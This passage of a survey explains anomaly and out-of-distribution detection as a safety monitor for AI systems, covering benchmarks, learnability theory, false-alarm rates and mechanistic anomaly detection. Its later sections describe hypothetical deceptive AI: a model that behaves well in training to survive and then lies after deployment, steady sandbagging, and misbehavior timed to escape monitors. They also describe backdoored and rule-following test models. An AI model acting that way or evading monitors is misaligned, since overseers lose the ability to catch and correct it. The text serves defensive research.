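| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH, which simplifies the activations before scoring | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH was the best of these four on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the softmax score on ImageNet was about 0.10 for far OOD images but only 0.02 for near OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far OOD data. The best near OOD result on ImageNet, 0.822, came from combining ASH with a classifier trained on heavily altered images.

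For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues classified datasets as near OOD based on how badly detectors did on them. This partly explains why near OOD scores are lower there, but not why they have improved more slowly.

They also tested whether detectors could ignore covariate shift, by counting familiar objects as normal even when the images were blurred or in a different artistic style. On near OOD data from ImageNet, the AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10, and that of the softmax score fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

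### Larger models and text, 2025 and 2026

Training models on more data has helped with the near OOD problem but has not solved it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested models of many sizes, up to a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data. To set an upper bound on performance, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. With this classifier, even the largest model's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of unfamiliar images. The best ordinary detector scored lower than the classifier at every model size.

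At a fixed threshold the results look worse. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ImageNet photographs, a false alarm rate of 5%. Across 14 models, detectors based on the classifier's output missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

A similar test used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. At the same 5% false alarm rate, a detector based on its uncertainty scores missed more than 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 92% from another, compared with 95% for random guessing.

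SNLI, the dataset with the higher miss rate, uses the same three-way task with descriptions of photographs. A model that had learned the task well might answer many of these examples correctly, and there would then be little reason to flag them. BART's accuracy on those examples would show whether the missed alarms mattered.

Balachandran also tested a language model, RoBERTa, on posts from online discussion groups, leaving one group out of training at a time. When the missing group was about Macintosh hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier that had seen labeled examples of the missing group reached 0.88. The measurements therefore contained much of the information needed to distinguish the missing group from the others, but the detectors could not find it without examples.

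BART and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and in these tests each had a known training set and a fixed list of answers. General-purpose language models have neither. Their training data cover much of the public internet, and they can answer in any words, so it is difficult to assemble a second dataset that is clearly unfamiliar to them. Developers of a detector for such a model have to choose a narrower definition of normal, such as the requests that a particular service usually receives. The benchmark results from images and small text classifiers provide little evidence of how well that would work.

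### Should a monitor flag unfamiliar inputs or mistakes?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A monitor for a self-driving car or a surgical robot is meant to stop wrong predictions before they cause harm, and whether an input came from the training distribution is only a clue to whether the prediction is wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and propose grading monitors on how well they reject inputs outside it.

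A model can be right about an unfamiliar input. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the photographs stop being "in distribution". A detector that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented.

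A model can also be wrong about a familiar input, and an OOD detector is supposed to accept such inputs. Guérin and colleagues measured how many of these errors there were by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They used 27 unfamiliar datasets and two classifiers for each. A third of the datasets contained new classes, a third altered photographs, and a third adversarial attacks, which are images changed slightly to fool the classifier. With new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. With altered photographs and attacks, it missed more and also rejected many correct predictions.

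The 7% figure depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of inputs belong to new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, and the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs is $e$. A perfect OOD detector then catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e}$$

If half of the inputs are unfamiliar and $e$ is 5%, the detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% of the inputs are unfamiliar, it catches 17%, because most errors are then on familiar inputs. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs.

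Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on all 54 combinations of dataset and classifier. The results depended on whether they graded the monitors on catching unfamiliar inputs or on catching errors. For example, the monitor Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at catching unfamiliar inputs. The share of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, when they removed training images the classifier had misclassified from its reference data.

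Some later researchers have accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the inputs came from. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, also adopts the distinction. Grading detectors on how well they catch errors is as old as the OOD benchmark. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax score on both error detection and OOD detection in 2016, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 at telling correct from incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10.

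A developer can estimate how often a classifier makes ordinary errors, such as confusing cats and dogs, by testing it on more cats and dogs, and can then decide whether that rate is acceptable. The developer can't estimate the error rate this way for kinds of input nobody thought of, and this difference matters for safety. Dietterich's group wanted detectors for those unfamiliar inputs, and a detector that catches them is valuable even if it misses every ordinary error.

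Testing a monitor on errors doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen inputs either, because a researcher must still choose the test inputs. If all of them are familiar, the test doesn't show how the monitor performs in new situations, so Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar data. The approach also requires a correct answer for every input, which is easy to provide for photographs of cats but much harder for an agent carrying out a long task.

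### Do the detectors measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li and colleagues accept that someone may want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but argue that the usual detectors do not measure this. The softmax score and similar scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. Methods such as the Mahalanobis distance measure whether an input's activations are far from those of the training data.

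A detector's score can fail to reflect how unfamiliar an input is, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had not needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

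Uncertainty can also mislead when a photograph is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the classifier is unsure. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. This is less of a failure for someone who wants to catch errors, because a prediction about an ambiguous photograph may well be wrong. The softmax score is therefore better suited to catching errors, which is Guérin's concern, than to detecting unfamiliar images, which is what the benchmark measures.

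Activations often contain useful differences, but a detector can't identify in advance which ones will matter. Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage by computing it from only the combinations of activations that best separated the familiar images from a given unfamiliar set. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the best combinations for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others.

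Their objection to generative models is more general. Let $p(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs, $q(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is unfamiliar is

$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

Training data give information about $p$ but not about $q$. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values that follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar values that follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally unlikely under the familiar curve, so a detector based on $p$ alone gives them the same score, even if it models the familiar data perfectly. But the unfamiliar density is about 7 times the familiar density at 2 and about 1/400 of the familiar density at −2.

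Common remedies also lack information about $q$. One is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then handled bottles and cans correctly but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Another remedy, called outlier exposure, trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues found that training on outliers helped mainly when the test outliers resembled the training outliers.

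Balachandran responds to this critique and largely supports it. In 19 tests without the memo mistake, a classifier trained on labeled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran objects only that some failures that look fundamental come from fixable errors in building the test.

Li and colleagues call part of the error "irreducible", which is too strong outside their setup. They derived their ceiling from a linear classifier applied to one layer of one model. A more flexible classifier, an earlier layer or a different model might separate images that this one could not. Their claim is only that a model is unlikely to represent the difference between dogs and cats if its training gave it no need to. The critique is therefore strongest against narrow classifiers, such as one trained on three classes. Broad pretraining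 makes a model more likely to have learned the relevant difference, though a detector still needs a way to select which difference to use.

### From chosen datasets to unforeseen dangers

A benchmark result shows how a detector performs on the datasets in the benchmark. Researchers would need a representative sample of unforeseen dangers to estimate how often the detector will catch them, and nobody has one. Repeating the experiment doesn't solve this. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, the softmax score's near OOD result varied by only about 0.001 between training runs, whereas changing the unfamiliar text in the newspaper test moved the same score's result by 0.19. Designers can't tell which result to rely on unless they know what inputs the system will meet.

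Benchmarks also don't weight errors by their consequences, so mistaking an unknown flower for a known one counts as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. Researchers usually build the unfamiliar set from new kinds of objects, so they rarely test for dangers that come from familiar objects in new arrangements, like the moved coin in Plaut's experiment.

Benchmarks are good at exposing bad detectors. Images of house numbers are an easy case, and a detector that rates them as more normal than its own training photographs should not be relied on for anything important. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence that a detector is good, because it may separate two datasets by a difference, such as texture or writing style, that is unrelated to the next danger it needs to detect.

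## Theoretical limits of detecting the unusual

Benchmarks show how detectors perform on particular datasets, while theorists have asked what any detector could achieve. Their answers depend heavily on what a detector's designers can assume about the cases it will encounter.

### Unusual and dangerous

An anomaly detector measures how unusual a case is, but a safety engineer wants to know whether the case will lead to harm. A case can be unusual but harmless, or ordinary but harmful.

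| | Leads to harm | Does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | A self-driving car takes an overturned truck for open road | A newspaper drifts across the road |
| Ordinary | The car fails to see a pedestrian on a clear day | The car follows its usual route |

Kumar's article on Dietterich gives the example of a newspaper. A human driver recognizes it and drives on, but a car that brakes for every unfamiliar object might cause a collision.

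Ordinary cases that lead to harm are the harder problem, because even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag them. According to *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a classifier's training data often include examples it gets wrong, so an image can be part of the reference data and still produce a mistake. Other failures start in the system itself rather than in its input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes faults in a system's interaction with its surroundings from faults in its development and in its hardware. Fog on a runway shows up in the camera image, but a programming mistake or a damaged chip can cause a wrong result even when the image is normal.

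Harm can also follow from a correct answer. A chemistry assistant may accurately answer a routine question about a toxic substance for someone who plans to poison a neighbor. The kind of monitor Guérin and colleagues recommend, which looks for the model's errors, would miss this case too.

Despite these limits, an anomaly alarm is still informative if harm is more common among unusual cases than among ordinary ones. How much more common it is depends on the system.

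### When a detector can learn

Even if designers care only about unfamiliarity, no method can detect it in every situation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues proved that a detector trained solely on familiar data cannot learn to recognize unfamiliar data without assumptions about how the two differ.

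Their formal definition starts from a "domain" $D$, which combines a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the share $\alpha$ of cases that are unfamiliar. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar cases and picks a rule from a set $H$. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$ in that domain. OOD detection is learnable over a set of domains if a single algorithm satisfies

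$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\right]\le \varepsilon(n)\quad\text{for every } D,\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

The algorithm only has to approach the best rule in $H$ as the sample grows, at a rate $\varepsilon(n)$ that holds for every domain in the set.

If familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, no algorithm can reliably learn the best detection rule from familiar examples alone. Suppose a detector measures only the length of an insect. Familiar insects are spread evenly between 1 and 3 cm and unfamiliar ones between 2 and 4 cm, so half of each group falls between 2 and 3 cm. If 10% of insects are unfamiliar, the best rule is to accept those overlapping lengths. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule is to reject them. The best rule has an error rate of 5% in each situation, and the wrong one has an error rate of 45%. But the familiar training examples look the same in both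 situations, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which rule is better. Rejecting a random half of the insects in the overlap gives an error rate of 25% in both situations.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for every $\alpha$ if detection is to be learnable:

$$\inf_{h\in H}R^{\alpha}_D(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_{h\in H}R^{\text{in}}_D(h)+\alpha\inf_{h\in H}R^{\text{out}}_D(h)$$

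Here $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the risks on familiar and unfamiliar cases alone. In the example, accepting everything gives zero risk on familiar insects and rejecting everything gives zero risk on unfamiliar ones, so the right side is 0. The left side is 0.05 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, because one rule cannot both accept and reject everything. Since the set of all possible domains includes overlapping ones like this, OOD detection is not learnable over that set whenever $H$ contains rules that disagree about what is unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUROC, so the problem remains even without a threshold.

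Detection can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Suppose every insect carries one of 2,000 arbitrary codes, half of them used by familiar species, and the detector has seen 100 of the familiar codes. It has no way to distinguish the remaining 900 familiar codes from the 1,000 unfamiliar ones. It can reject every code it has not seen, which flags 90% of the familiar codes, or accept them all and miss every unfamiliar one. A larger sample would eventually cover all the familiar codes, but if the supply of codes were unlimited, no fixed sample size would be enough for every domain.

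The formal version concerns the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. Fang and colleagues proved that it does not make detection learnable, even without overlap, if the rules can accept unlimited numbers of cases and each case is rejected by at least one rule. For detectors made from fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much in practice. A small CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images.

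Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different methods.

### Assumptions that make learning possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought this picture too pessimistic, because detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. They relaxed the definition of learnability to let the required sample size depend on the domain. The algorithm must still finish, but nobody can say in advance how much data it will need.

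| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar cases | Sample size may vary by domain | One sample size for all domains |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes smoothly | Learnable | Learnable if the familiar region has a limited size |
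| No overlap, and the familiar region has no holes or dents (two or more dimensions) | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| The same, and the familiar distribution has a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

Where there is a gap, the algorithm accepts a new case if and only if it is within $\tau$ of a training example, because no domain consistent with the training data could make such a case unfamiliar. The algorithm never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its false alarms disappear as training examples fill the familiar region.

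But filling that region can take many examples. If each of $d$ measurements ranges over a distance of $10\tau$, covering the whole region takes at least $5^d$ examples, which is 25 for two measurements and almost 10 million for ten. Real data are often less spread out because measurements tend to vary together.

These are worst-case results. An impossibility theorem shows that each algorithm fails on some domain in the set, but the domains engineers meet in practice may be easier. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmark data have properties that make detection easier, which would fit the high scores on far OOD images and the lower ones on near OOD images. Relying on detection for safety means assuming that future dangers will also be far from normal cases. Familiar data cannot test that assumption, so designers have to justify it in some other way.

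### Why low density does not define an anomaly

Many detectors treat a case as anomalous if it has a low probability density under the familiar distribution. Nalisnick and colleagues found generative models that rated unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) showed in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the same thing can happen when the density is exactly right, so a badly learned density is not the only possible explanation.

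Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how the data are measured. Suppose insects are between 1 and 3 mm long, and the density at length $x$ is $x/4$. The density is 0.25 at 1 mm and 0.75 at 3 mm, so the smallest insects look most unusual. Cubing each length gives a rough measure of weight and loses no information, since the length can be recovered from its cube. On this new scale, the density is 0.083 for the smallest insects and 0.028 for the largest, so the largest look most unusual.

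The general rule, for any smooth and reversible change of description $f$, is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The last factor measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. In the example, the stretch is $3x^2$, which is 3 at 1 mm and 27 at 3 mm.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that this freedom is almost unlimited. Take any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, meaning one with no holes or dents, and any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Then a continuous, reversible change of description exists for which

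$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=s(x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

Depending on how the data are described, ranking cases by density can produce any order from normal to anomalous. When the data have two or more dimensions, a change of description can even swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution the same. Converting the data to a well-understood shape, such as a bell curve, therefore does not determine how individual cases rank.

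A common alternative is to flag cases whose density is far from the average, whether too low or too high. This would catch the run of 100 heads that a likelihood test misses, but its results also depend on how the data are described. Some descriptions spread the data evenly, so every case has the same density and neither method can single any out.

Engineers often inherit a description of their data without examining it, for example from the way a camera records color or software shrinks an image. They seldom choose one to hide anomalies, and the theorem does not show that the usual descriptions are bad. Le Lan and Dinh constructed a picture with a few white pixels among dark ones, which a person notices immediately. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of shades that their density equals that of the black ones, and density methods flag only a particular dark gray.

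The formula does not apply directly to text, because a sentence has a probability rather than a density. Le Lan and Dinh see a similar problem in how designers divide text into units. Whether "color" and "colour" count as one word or two changes the probability of a sentence without changing its meaning.

One remedy is to divide the density of familiar data by a background density representing possible anomalies. Changing how the data are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the background means guessing what anomalies will look like. Li and colleagues reached the same obstacle from Bayes' rule.

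### The guarantee for open-category detection

Dietterich's group avoided the impossibility results by giving the detector more than familiar data. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, proved that the threshold method described earlier catches a chosen share of unfamiliar cases with high probability, given enough data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The proof requires the labeled and unlabeled samples already described and at least an upper bound on the share of unfamiliar cases in the unlabeled sample. It also assumes that future unfamiliar cases come from the same distribution as those in the unlabeled sample, although their frequency may differ. If the designers know only an upper bound, the detector must also tend to give unfamiliar cases higher scores than familiar ones.

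The guarantee holds even when the detector is poor. If the detector assigns scores at random, the method can still catch 95% of the unfamiliar cases by setting the threshold so low that it also flags about 95% of the familiar ones. This satisfies the guarantee but is useless in practice. Fang and colleagues count errors on both kinds of case, which is another reason the two results do not conflict.

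In experiments with artificial data, Liu and colleagues aimed to catch 98% of the unfamiliar cases. When 1% of the unlabeled sample was unfamiliar, the method caught an average of 71% of those cases with 100 cases in each sample and 93% with 10,000. When 10% was unfamiliar, it caught 97.5% with 10,000. The theorem's guarantee is very cautious, since it would have required about 860,000 cases to ensure what the method reliably achieved with those 10,000.

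False alarms were a bigger obstacle. On six standard datasets, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and it was higher on images. Overestimating the unfamiliar share by one percentage point or less raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points, but the false alarm rate by 1 to 34 points.

The assumption that matters most for safety is that the unlabeled sample already contains the kinds of unfamiliar case the detector will later be used on. The method therefore covers cases that nobody has labeled, such as an unrecorded beetle that is common in the streams where the team collects insects, but not a danger that first appears after the team has collected its sample. Covering such new dangers was part of the original appeal of anomaly detection.

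### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 sessions, 10 of which are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 9 or 10 harmful sessions and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}=\frac{9.5}{9.5+9{,}999.9}\approx 0.001$$

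Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though this detector would do very well on a benchmark, with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that look for break-ins to computers. He concluded that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits their performance. In the example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add half a real alarm on average. Lowering the false alarm rate changes much more:

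| False alarm rate | False alarms per million sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

In a later version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson added that the necessary false alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases. A rate that low is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.001%, its developers would have to run it on about 300,000 normal sessions without a false alarm.

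The effect is strong even for less rare events. In an example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture, 1% of network traffic consists of attacks and the detector is right 90% of the time, yet about 92% of its alarms are false.

A second check can make the number of alarms manageable. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor examines only the flagged sessions, detecting 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. About 100 false alarms and 8 or 9 real cases remain, so about one in 13 of the sessions people review would be harmful. Because the second monitor examines only 1% of the traffic, it can cost 100 times as much per session as the first for the same total cost. However, the two checks together catch about 86% of the harmful sessions, compared with 95% for the first alone.

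This calculation assumes that the second monitor's mistakes are mostly independent of the first one's. If the second monitor also tends to flag strange but harmless sessions, it may flag 30% of the first monitor's false alarms, leaving 3,000. A second monitor therefore helps most when it checks for something other than unusualness, such as evidence of damage.

Operators can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposed "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to responding to every alarm or ignoring them all. Repeated alarms about the same user can be informative. If false alarms were independent, a harmless user would trigger two in a row only once in 10,000 pairs of sessions. But a harmless user with odd habits may trigger an alarm in every session.

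Rare events cause the same difficulty for every kind of monitor, including probes and misuse classifiers, but anomaly detectors also flag harmless oddities by design. Developers who have examples of harm can train a classifier to ignore such oddities. An anomaly detector set to flag the most unusual 1% of normal sessions will raise about 10,000 false alarms per million normal sessions, however safe the service becomes.

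### Strategic misbehavior

Anomaly detection works best when harm and unusual circumstances tend to occur together. Accidents often fit this pattern, because designers have tested a system in ordinary conditions and fixed the failures they found there. But an AI system that pursued a harmful goal of its own could misbehave during routine work, when nothing about the situation would stand out.

Liu and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not apply to adversaries, because it requires unfamiliar cases to come from a fixed distribution and an adversary can change what it does. They say that adversarial settings need a different form of guarantee.

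A simple bound shows what is at stake. Let $P_{\text{harm}}$ and $P_{\text{normal}}$ be the distributions of whatever the detector observes in harmful and normal sessions. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For every possible detector,

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{harm}},P_{\text{normal}})$$

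If the total variation distance between the distributions of harmful and harmless sessions is 0.1, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 11% of the harmful sessions. If the distance is zero, no detector can do better than chance.

The bound depends on what the detector observes. A detector that reads only the topic and style of a conversation may find nothing unusual, while one that reads the model's activations may find something. A network computes its activations from its input, so if a model behaves well in one session and badly in another, and random variation in its output doesn't explain the change, then something in the inputs must differ and the model must be responding to it in its activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection rests on this idea, but only experiments can show whether a detector finds that difference among the harmless variation in a model's activations.

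The reply is much weaker if the misbehavior is constant. If a model does slightly worse work than it could on every task of a common type, none of its sessions on those tasks will be unusual, so developers would need to compare it with something else, such as a model they trust.

Another reply is that chances to do serious harm may be rare. Most sessions give a model no access to a company's backups or payment system. Suppose that only 1,000 of the million sessions provide such access and that all 10 harmful ones are among them. Reviewers who examined all 1,000 and recognized every harmful session would find one per hundred, compared with one per thousand among the detector's alarms.

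But if designers can name the dangerous kinds of access, they can restrict or log them with an ordinary rule. Anomaly detection helps only with opportunities that nobody listed. It also helps less as companies give AI agents broad access for everyday work, because the opportunities are then no longer unusual.

### Very broad training data

It is hard to say what lies outside the training distribution of a language model trained on much of the public internet, and a dangerous request may be well inside it. Fraudulent emails are common online, so a request to write one resembles plenty of training text. A harmless request, such as one for a limerick in Finnish about parking regulations, may combine familiar elements in a way the training data never did. Broader training data therefore tend to weaken the connection between unfamiliarity and danger.

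The boundary was already unclear for image classifiers. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun that interpolation, in which a new case lies within the region spanned by the training examples, almost never happens with data as complex as images, even for test images from the same dataset. Nearly every new image is therefore outside the training data by this geometric standard, even though almost every subject appears somewhere on the internet.

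Guérin and colleagues consider a more practical definition, in which a set of inputs is out of distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This makes the term precise. However, because the definition applies to sets, it can show that performance is declining but not which individual inputs to reject.

Narrower reference data, such as the usual requests to one service, makes it possible again to separate usual inputs from unusual ones. A bank's customer assistant rarely receives requests for poetry or computer code, so a detector that uses the bank's own records as reference data can flag them, even though the underlying model was trained on millions of examples of both. But the detector will also flag questions about a new type of account.

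Engineers in aviation and self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system should work, such as the permitted weather, lighting and angle of approach for an aircraft landing by camera. A monitor can then check those conditions directly, without estimating how unusual they are. However, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot fully specify the conditions a system will face.

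## Experiments on anomalies inside language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tries to detect when a model answers a request for an unusual reason, even if the request is ordinary. Records of the requests alone cannot reveal this. If MAD works, it can flag a dangerous request that looks familiar without flagging strange but harmless ones. Researchers have tested it mostly on small language models that they trained to misbehave.

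### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. "ELK" stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting what a model represents internally but does not report. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model predicts the same pictures of a diamond whether the diamond will stay in the vault or a thief will tamper with the cameras so that it only seems to be there. The owner therefore can't tell from the prediction whether the diamond is safe, even if the model's internal computation distinguishes the two situations.

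Christiano starts from reference cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the model's computation produces consistent pictures of the diamond. In a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, the researchers would check whether this explanation still applies.

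Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The normal explanation for the unchanged picture then fails, because the atoms are different. Christiano argues that it would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance engineered to leave everything looking the same.

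In more general terms, let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts a visible diamond, and let $D$ be the reference cases. For a new input $x^*$, a detector has to work out how much of the difference

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the normal reasons. Imagine that $f$ adds up a contribution from the diamond's presence and a contribution from tampered cameras. In the reference cases, presence contributes between 0.6 and 1 and tampering contributes nothing. A new case scores 0.9, which is an ordinary total, but 0.1 of it comes from presence and 0.8 from tampering. That split is the anomaly. Real networks do not come with labeled contributions, so most of the difficulty lies in finding them.

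A detector that looks for unusual inputs would flag a request for a Finnish limerick about parking regulations, even if the model wrote it the way it writes any other poem. It would not flag a routine programming question that mentions the year in which the model was set to start writing insecure code. A mechanistic detector should flag the programming question and ignore the limerick. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, compares the approach to interpretability research, except that the detector only has to register that the reasons for the model's output have changed, and nobody has to understand them.

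Christiano hoped that anomaly detection would help with deception. In his example, a model has the goal of maximizing paperclips. During training it predicts videos accurately because it has concluded that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviors use the model's knowledge of the world, but he hoped a detector could tell honest reporting from strategic reporting. Operators could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. He accepted that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody could judge the flagged case correctly.

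Neither Christiano nor anyone else had an adequate definition of "explanation", which left a large gap in the proposal. The center was devoting about a third of its research effort to that definition and another third to how to use explanations once they were found. Christiano also saw a good chance that finding explanations for real models would be impossible. Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about the idea for a podcast, and they discussed how to define a mechanistic anomaly and how such anomalies relate to bad behavior, since the reason for a behavior can be unusual but harmless.

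Researchers could begin experiments without first defining an anomaly. Christiano suggested starting with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers can plant a backdoor themselves, so they know exactly which cases a detector should flag. He expected that recognizing a trigger when it arrives would be far easier than finding a backdoor by inspecting the model beforehand.

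He also proposed less artificial tests. A model may write that a character screams because it represents the character either as frightened or as excited. A detector given only frightened screams as reference data should flag the excited ones.

### Alice, Bob and an average of 0.95

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test that lies between a simple backdoor and the diamond in the vault. They trained language models to answer questions as accurately as they could when the prompt named Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, science and several other topics.

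One template asks whether a character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. A faulty rule might be to say yes for every capital city. Bob would then often be right, so a supervisor who checked a few answers might not notice that the model was using the wrong method.

The researchers fitted their detector only to Alice's easy questions. At each layer of the network, they trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations. For each new question, they used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the probes' outputs lay from Alice's usual pattern. They then measured how well this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They fitted the detector on easy questions and tested it on hard ones because people may be able to check a model's answers only on easy questions. This also meant that a detector could fail by treating difficulty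 itself as an anomaly.

The average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on the topics where the model had learned the two behaviors most distinctly. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group whose members and collaborators wrote the paper, later pointed out a flaw in the test. The name "Alice" appeared in every normal prompt and no anomalous prompt, so a detector could get a perfect score by reacting to the name, without picking up anything about how the model reached its answer.

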